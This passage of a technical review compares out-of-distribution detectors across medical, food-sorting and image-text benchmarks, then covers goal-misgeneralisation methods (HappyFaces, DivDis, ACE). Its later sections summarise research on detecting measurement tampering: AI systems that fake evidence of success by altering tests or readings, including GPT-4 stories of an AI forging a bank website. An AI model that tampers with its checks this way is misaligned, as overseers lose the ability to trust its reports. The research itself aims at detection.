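| Information used | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 66.1 | 70.7 | 92.1 |
| Features and classifier output | 57.2 | 50.7 | 69.9 |
| Classifier output only | 55.8 | 49.5 | 52.1 |

Detectors that use only the classifier's output, as MSP does, were hardly better than guessing. The four best detectors on the stroke and tumour scans were an ensemble version of Mahalanobis, ViM, Residual, and ordinary Mahalanobis, all scoring above 93 on both. On ImageNet-1K near-OOD, Mahalanobis had scored about 20 points below MSP, so choosing a detector for these brain scans by its ImageNet results would have been a serious mistake.

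Each benchmark has only one trained classifier and between 181 and 427 familiar test images. That is too little evidence to rank ViM against the Mahalanobis ensemble, but a 40-point gap between groups is hard to attribute to chance. The brain classifier has only two outputs, which give a detector like MSP very little information and may explain part of the gap. The number of outputs can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is larger on PhaKIR, with seven classes, than on MIDOG, with three.

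### Food on a sorting machine

For industrial sorting, the published figures allow a direct comparison of detector rankings. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed nuts, grains, sweets and other small objects as they fell through a sorting machine in front of a blue light. The dataset has 3.1 million pictures in 444 classes. A manual check of 63,936 pictures found only 25 with unexpected objects, so contamination is unlikely to distort the results much.

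The four tasks are classifying 7 kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, and 324 kinds of food. Other foods are the near-OOD data, and 51 classes of non-food objects, such as glass and stones, are the far-OOD data. Krumpl and colleagues call ordinary photographs from ImageNet and three other datasets "extreme-OOD", and add 25 types of synthetic image, such as plain colours and noise. They trained a ResNet-18 and a small transformer from scratch, three times each, and ran 22 post-hoc detectors on them.

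The table compares near-OOD AUROC on these tasks with OpenOOD's scores on ImageNet-1K for nine detectors that appear in both. It leaves out ASH because Krumpl and colleagues report two versions with very different scores.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | ICONIC-444 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.4 | 81.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 83.0 |
| MSP | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 73.8 |
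| GradNorm | 73.0 | 69.7 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 85.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 84.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 82.3 |

Nine detectors make 36 pairs, and 18 of them change order, so τ is 1 − 2 × 18/36 = 0, and knowing the ImageNet ranking doesn't help predict this one. Seventeen of the 18 changes involve ViM, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis, which all measure where a picture's features lie. These three move from the bottom three places to first, second and fourth. The other six detectors keep their order except that ReAct and relative Mahalanobis swap places, so τ among the six is 0.87.

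Krumpl and colleagues attribute the advantage of these detectors to the uniform pictures, which produce tighter clusters of features. On the 324-class task, the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them was 3.67, compared with 1.31 on ImageNet. Yet ReAct and similar methods began to overtake ViM, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis on that task, so tight clusters cannot be the full explanation. The number of classes also seems to matter, as it did between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although the larger food task also has coarser distinctions between classes.

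The best detector overall was GRAM, which compares correlations among features at several layers of the network with those in the training data. It came first in all four categories and kept its high rank on the 324-class task. With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, it still accepted 35.7% of near-OOD and 19.8% of far-OOD ones. It also made some glaring errors, such as on the almond task, where the ResNet-18 version accepted 90.6% of wood pellets.

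A factory that rejects 5% of its good food wastes too much of it, so Krumpl and colleagues also report errors at a threshold that accepts 99%. At that threshold, GRAM let through 54.6% of near-OOD pictures and 36.9% of far-OOD ones. Ranking the 22 detectors by this error rate instead of average AUROC moves OpenMax, an early open-set detector, from fourth to thirteenth and MSP from twelfth to twentieth.

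Pretraining on web images did not solve the problem. CLIP with carefully chosen descriptions labelled only 34.7% of the almond pictures correctly. Its usual detector, MCM, had an AUROC of 22.9 on extreme-OOD, which means it tended to give ordinary photographs higher in-distribution scores than the almonds it was supposed to accept.

### Level, sharpness and corpus

With CLIP, a user can build a classifier from a list of class names without training. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested whether rankings of detectors for such zero-shot classifiers hold across datasets and models. They used CLIP and two newer models that also match pictures with text, Google's SigLIP2 and Meta's PE-Core.

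Let ℓ_c be the cosine between the model's vectors for a picture and for the name of class c. The level is the largest cosine, max ℓ_c, and measures how well the picture matches any class name. The sharpness is max ℓ_c − mean ℓ_c, the amount by which the best match stands out from the average. (A second form of sharpness measures how far one region of the picture stands out from the rest.)

Suppose a classifier has three classes, all similar birds. A bird photograph has cosines of 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28, while a car photograph has 0.20, 0.16 and 0.15.

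| Picture | Level | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Car | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The largest-logit detector uses the level and correctly rates the bird as more familiar. MCM takes the largest softmax probability of the cosines, so like MSP it depends only on the differences between them. When the cosines are close together compared with the softmax temperature T, its score for K classes is approximately

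1/K + (max ℓ_c − mean ℓ_c)/(K·T).

MCM therefore measures only sharpness, and rates the car as slightly more familiar. With CLIP on CUB's 200 bird species, MCM accepts 26.1% of unfamiliar pictures at the usual 95% threshold, while the largest logit accepts 3.0%. MCM does better on ImageNet-1K, where a familiar picture usually has one clear match among 1,000 names. There it accepts 60.7% of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 75.7% for the largest logit.

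The detector NegLabel compares each picture with the class names and with about 10,000 other terms from an outside corpus, the English word database WordNet. Its error is 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on handwritten digits. In each test, about 90% or more of the words NegLabel selects are also on its ImageNet list, and these words describe the unfamiliar pictures much better in some tests than in others.

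### One dataset, two opposite orders

Results on Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, show how much the model alone can matter. Lower figures are better. MSP here multiplies the cosines by the model's usual scale before applying the softmax, and GL-MCM extends MCM with scores for parts of the picture.

| FPR@95 (%) on Caltech-101 | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.6 | 19.4 | 32.5 |
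| GL-MCM | 34.5 | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| MCM | 37.5 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| Largest logit | 45.5 | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Energy | 95.1 | 89.7 | 67.3 |

The top four detectors on CLIP rank in reverse order on SigLIP2. Energy is last on both, so six of the ten pairs change order and τ is 1 − 2 × 6/10 = −0.2. The test is imperfect because De la Jara and colleagues did not remove unfamiliar pictures that might show one of Caltech's classes. A model that recognises those objects better could therefore score worse.

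Caltech-101 is also an extreme case. Over the study's 13 test settings (12 single datasets and the average of DomainNet's six styles), the mean τ for these five detectors is 0.39 between CLIP and SigLIP2, and 0.53 between CLIP and PE-Core. Agreement is lower when the model stays the same and the dataset changes, with a mean τ of 0.20 over all pairs of settings for CLIP. Each value is rough because there are so few detectors, but moving a detector to new data is at least as good a reason to retest it as replacing the model.

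De la Jara and colleagues propose combining the signals so that the initial choice of detector matters less. Their method uses 1,000 unlabelled familiar pictures to convert the detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles, and keeps the lowest of the three. A picture at the 80th percentile for its MCM score, the 2nd for level and the 60th for sharpness gets a score of 2. On five CLIP tasks, this narrowed the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3.

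They had developed the method on those same tasks, so the results on the other models are stronger evidence. With all settings fixed in advance, it lowered MCM's average error by 14.3 points on SigLIP2 and 8.6 on PE-Core. But it made five of those ten individual results worse, and raised the largest logit's average error on SigLIP2 from 28.8% to 30.3%. Combining the signals reduces the risk of a very bad choice, but someone who already has a good detector for their data may get worse results from the combination.

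### Which conclusions survive

No detector or training method stays best through all these changes, and outlier exposure's large lead on small images did not carry over to larger datasets. The largest logit outperforms MSP more consistently. It had the higher average AUROC at both scales Wang and colleagues tested. On near-OOD foods it accepted 59.1% of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 68.8% for MSP, and it had the lower error in 32 of the 39 combinations of test setting and image-text model. ImageNet-1K with CLIP is one of the exceptions. Choosing the largest logit over MSP also helps little with the medical images, where detectors based only on the classifier's output performed close to chance.

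Mahalanobis is consistently weak on ImageNet and often does well on narrower subjects. With CLIP, it accepted 96% of unfamiliar pictures when ImageNet-1K was the familiar data, but at most 3% for birds, food, pets and satellite images. This fits its good results on brain scans and sorted food. Wang and colleagues did not test it, and De la Jara and colleagues left it out of their comparison between models, so the evidence covers changes of subject better than changes of model.

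As on CIFAR-100, some detectors do worse on far-OOD pictures than on near-OOD ones. On the sorting tasks, energy had an AUROC of 77.6 for other foods but only 69.3 for ordinary photographs. GRAM separated the ordinary photographs almost perfectly. With CLIP, energy accepted 58.7% of near-OOD pictures and 67.4% of far-OOD ones.

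## HappyFaces and ACE: from a face-image task to language models

In Colored MNIST, colour and shape disagree on some of the training digits, so a method can in principle learn from the exceptions. The labelled set in HappyFaces has no such exceptions. Each picture shows a face with a word written across it, and the word is "HAPPY" on every smiling face and "SAD" on every other face. A network could therefore fit the labels perfectly using either the expression or the word.

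The company Aligned AI released HappyFaces in 2022 and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Goal misgeneralisation means that a trained system pursues a goal that fitted its training data but is not the one its makers intended. If they wanted a classifier that reads facial expressions but got one that reads captions, it will call a frowning face happy whenever the caption is "HAPPY". Always preferring the face would not be safe either, because they might have wanted the caption reader. HappyFaces therefore requires both classifiers, so that someone can choose between them by labelling one frowning face marked "HAPPY".

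To find the two classifiers, a method uses a second, unlabelled set of pictures that also includes smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". The mix rate is the share of these conflicting pictures in the set. Aligned AI's two targets were to get both classifiers above 90% accuracy at the lowest possible mix rate, and to maximise average accuracy over mix rates from 0% to 30%. An average of 75% is poor, because two classifiers that both rely on the word would achieve it. The validation pictures contain all four combinations of expression and word equally, so one classifier would always be right and the other would be right half the time. Aligned AI's own method, unpublished at the time, reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% from 0% to 30%.

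### What the face task represents

Readers of the forum LessWrong questioned what HappyFaces measures. One thought it was closer to clustering than to out-of-distribution problems. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, use the labelled set to identify two of them, and assign the other two in both possible ways. The reader did not expect this method to win, but it shows how much an algorithm could gain from the task having exactly two features with two values each.

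Another reader asked what would stop people from cropping the pictures and training one classifier on the face and the other on the text. Aligned AI regarded that as cheating, since it uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. A commenter replied that a customer buying a safety system would want its engineers to use such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed, and described HappyFaces as a toy model of a tool that would help those engineers when features they had not thought about were no longer correlated after deployment.

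Waterbirds also came up in the discussion. In that dataset, the background is a strong shortcut for telling landbirds from waterbirds, but some training images show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. Many methods work by giving these exceptions more weight, which is impossible in HappyFaces because its training data has none. The commenter suggested deleting the exceptions from Waterbirds to get a task as hard as HappyFaces but more natural.

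### DivDis: two classifiers with independent answers

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, ran that version of Waterbirds to test their method, DivDis. It trains one network with several final layers, called heads, usually two. Both heads must predict the training labels, but on unlabelled pictures their answers ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ should be statistically independent. The penalty is their mutual information,

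L_MI = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) · log [ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) · p(ŷ₂)) ],

which is zero when one head's answer reveals nothing about the other's. The full objective is

(classification loss of both heads) + λ₁ L_MI + λ₂ L_reg,

where L_reg keeps a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label. Rewarding plain disagreement would not be enough. A head that always contradicted a word reader would disagree with it on every picture and still depend only on the word.

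DivDis then asks for labels on the pictures where the heads disagree most, 16 by default, and keeps the more accurate head. On Waterbirds without the exceptions, its accuracy was 82.4% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Two independently trained networks with the same selection step scored 36.0% on this measure, so the gain came from training the heads to differ rather than from the extra labels.

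DivDis's rank was less stable on the original datasets. When Lee and colleagues compared four methods tuned for the worst group, DivDis came second to JTT on Waterbirds, with 85.6% against 86.7%. It came last on CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the shortcut is gender, with 55.0% against JTT's 81.1%. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, DivDis came first on both datasets. On Camelyon17, it reached 90.4% and beat the five other methods they listed. They left out SwAV, which had reached 91.4% in the WILDS 2.0 experiments.

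A contest inspired by HappyFaces, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), shows how much a small change of feature can matter. Its pictures also combine faces with a written word. DivDis got 97% when the facial feature was hair colour, but only 64% when it was age, where reading the word alone would give 50%. EffiSciences describe hair colour as much simpler to classify. (The age result came from training on a subset of the pictures, which may explain part of the gap.)

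### ACE: disagreement on selected pictures

Independence between heads is the right target for HappyFaces only at a mix rate of 50%. At 10%, a perfect face classifier and a perfect word classifier agree on 90% of the pictures. If smiles and frowns are equally common, the two classifiers' predictions have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, so DivDis penalises this correct pair and pushes the heads to disagree on pictures where face and word match. D-BAT, a similar method, rewards disagreement on every unlabelled picture, which is correct only at a mix rate of 100%.

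*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user set a lower bound on the mix rate. ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", and several of its developers work at Aligned AI. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a bound of 10%, ACE selects the 50 pictures the heads are most likely to label "happy, sad" and the 50 they are most likely to label "sad, happy". If the first head gives a picture a 90% chance of being happy and the second gives it 40%, the probability of "happy, sad" is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

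Call the two selected groups A and B, each with k pictures, and write 1 for happy and 0 for sad. The loss on the unlabelled data is

L_T = −(1/k) Σ_{x in A} [log p₁(1|x) + log p₂(0|x)] − (1/k) Σ_{x in B} [log p₁(0|x) + log p₂(1|x)].

ACE adds this term, multiplied by a weight, to the classification loss of both heads. Minimising it makes the heads more confident on examples where they already lean towards different labels. ACE repeats the selection for every batch and usually raises the bound gradually from zero, so that small initial differences can grow into two distinct classifiers.

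Because ACE leaves the remaining pictures alone, a perfect face reader paired with a perfect word reader has zero loss whenever the rate of each kind of conflict is at or above the bound. But other pairs can reach zero too. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may learn to disagree over some unrelated feature while still fitting the labels. The user also has to know roughly how common conflicts are. ACE's validation loss gives a useful hint, but Daniels and colleagues knew the true mix rates when they chose the cut-off for interpreting it.

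### Results on images and sentences

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets whose shortcut matched the label perfectly in training. One dataset consisted of points on a plane, four of images and one of sentence pairs. For the sentence pairs, the network had to recognise contradictions, and the shortcut was negation words. They varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and averaged accuracy on the intended feature and the shortcut.

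ACE with a 10% bound did best at a mix rate of 10%, and ACE with a 50% bound did best from 50% upwards. The 50% version did poorly when conflicts were rarer than its bound. DivDis had its best results at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as expected from their penalties. The ranking of the methods therefore changed with the share of conflicts in the unlabelled set, even though the kinds of data stayed the same.

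They also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds, where some training images show birds on mismatched backgrounds. The last column gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

| Accuracy (%) | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
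| ERM | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |

ACE with the higher bound learned the background much better than DivDis did. Its lead of 3.2 points on the worst combination is weak evidence of a real difference, since DivDis's figure has an error of 8.1 points. DivDis scored far below the 85.6% that Lee and colleagues had reported, perhaps because Daniels and colleagues tuned without labels from the test data.

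### Measurement tampering

The later work on language models used a task from Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues' *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They were concerned about AI systems that fake evidence of success instead of succeeding, such as a coding system that alters the tests its program has to pass.

One of the four datasets consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber act on the vault, and the program then measures the vault's shine and hardness and checks whether its printed description contains "Diamond". In a fake success, the diamond is gone, but a rock provides the hardness reading and altered code produces the other two. A second dataset contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes plans to forge the company's bank website instead of meeting it. GPT-4 also judges what an auditor would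 find.

A detector has a trusted set, where the measurements always match the real outcome, and an untrusted set, where they may not. It has to score real successes higher than fake ones, and AUROC again measures how well it does this. ACE uses the trusted set as it used the labelled faces, and the untrusted set as it used the unlabelled ones. Fake successes are the only conflicts that matter here, so ACE uses one kind of disagreement between its heads instead of two. The right head is the one that answers "no" when the two disagree, so identifying it takes no further labels.

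The strongest detector relies on botched attempts at tampering, which leave some readings good and others bad. HappyFaces has no equivalent. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier on the language model's internal features, to recognise these inconsistent cases, hoping that successful tampering would look similar. When Daniels and colleagues reran this probe, it had the highest AUROC on both datasets, 0.985 for the diamonds and 0.961 for the stories. ACE with a 10% bound came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds. On both datasets ACE beat DivDis, and DivDis beat two simple baselines. ACE didn't use the individual readings from the untrusted set, so it might still be useful against a system that leaves no traces of failed attempts.

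### How far the image ranking carried over

On the six earlier datasets, ACE with a 10% bound beat DivDis when 10% of the unlabelled examples were conflicts. It also beat DivDis on the tampering tasks, where the share of fake successes was also about 10%. On Waterbirds, where about half of the unlabelled pictures are conflicts, the same version of ACE did worse than DivDis. The mix rate therefore predicted the winner on these language tasks better than the Waterbirds ranking did. This is more useful than finding the same ranking on both tasks, because the mix rate offers a reason for the result.

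This agreement covers only one pair of methods, whose order would match by chance half the time. The tampering tests did not include D-BAT, and the image tasks could not have identified the winning probe, because their pictures have no separate readings to compare. Results on the tampering tests also vary between teams. Roger and colleagues had reported 0.86 for their probe on the stories, 0.10 below the later figure. Daniels and colleagues suspect that differences in the underlying trained model explain the gap.

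Daniels and colleagues tested only the diamonds and the stories, and this choice of language tasks probably helped too. In the original experiments, four specialised techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamonds and three on the stories, but only two did on a dataset of rewritten texts, and none did when the task was to decide whether a program that passes its tests is correct. Roger and colleagues consider that last task the closest to a problem developers will soon face, and the diamonds the least realistic.

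*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared ways of training a language model further after its initial training, and also found that no method was best on every task. Learning from preferences between answers could be more robust in mathematics, while imitating example answers was more robust on complex tasks that depended heavily on context.

### Spanish code and English prose

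An experiment posted on LessWrong recreated the ambiguity of HappyFaces in text. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose. When they then gave it Spanish prose and English passages containing code, it sorted them by language. Someone who had wanted a code detector would not have seen this problem in the training results.

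They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, such as formality, lying and writing in capitals. A single strength value per feature correctly predicted which of two features the model would learn for 92.4% of the pairs left out of the fit. The feature rankings were similar in four other language models, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92. The correlation was lower, at 0.63, when the researchers kept the same model but changed the training method, training only a probe on its internal features.

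Lying and flattery were among the weakest features, so a lie detector is especially likely to learn a shortcut. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fully trained model rely on it more, but hardly affected the probe. An automated research system ran much of the work, and the researchers think the overall story is about 80% likely to be correct. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found a related shortcut, in which language models associate a subject area with particular sentence structures.

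The experiment tested a simpler remedy instead of DivDis or ACE. It added one of the two conflicting combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. For code and language, that could mean adding Spanish prose with the label "prose". The model then handled the other combination correctly for 69% of the pairs. Most of the failures involved features such as lying, which were much weaker than the shortcut.
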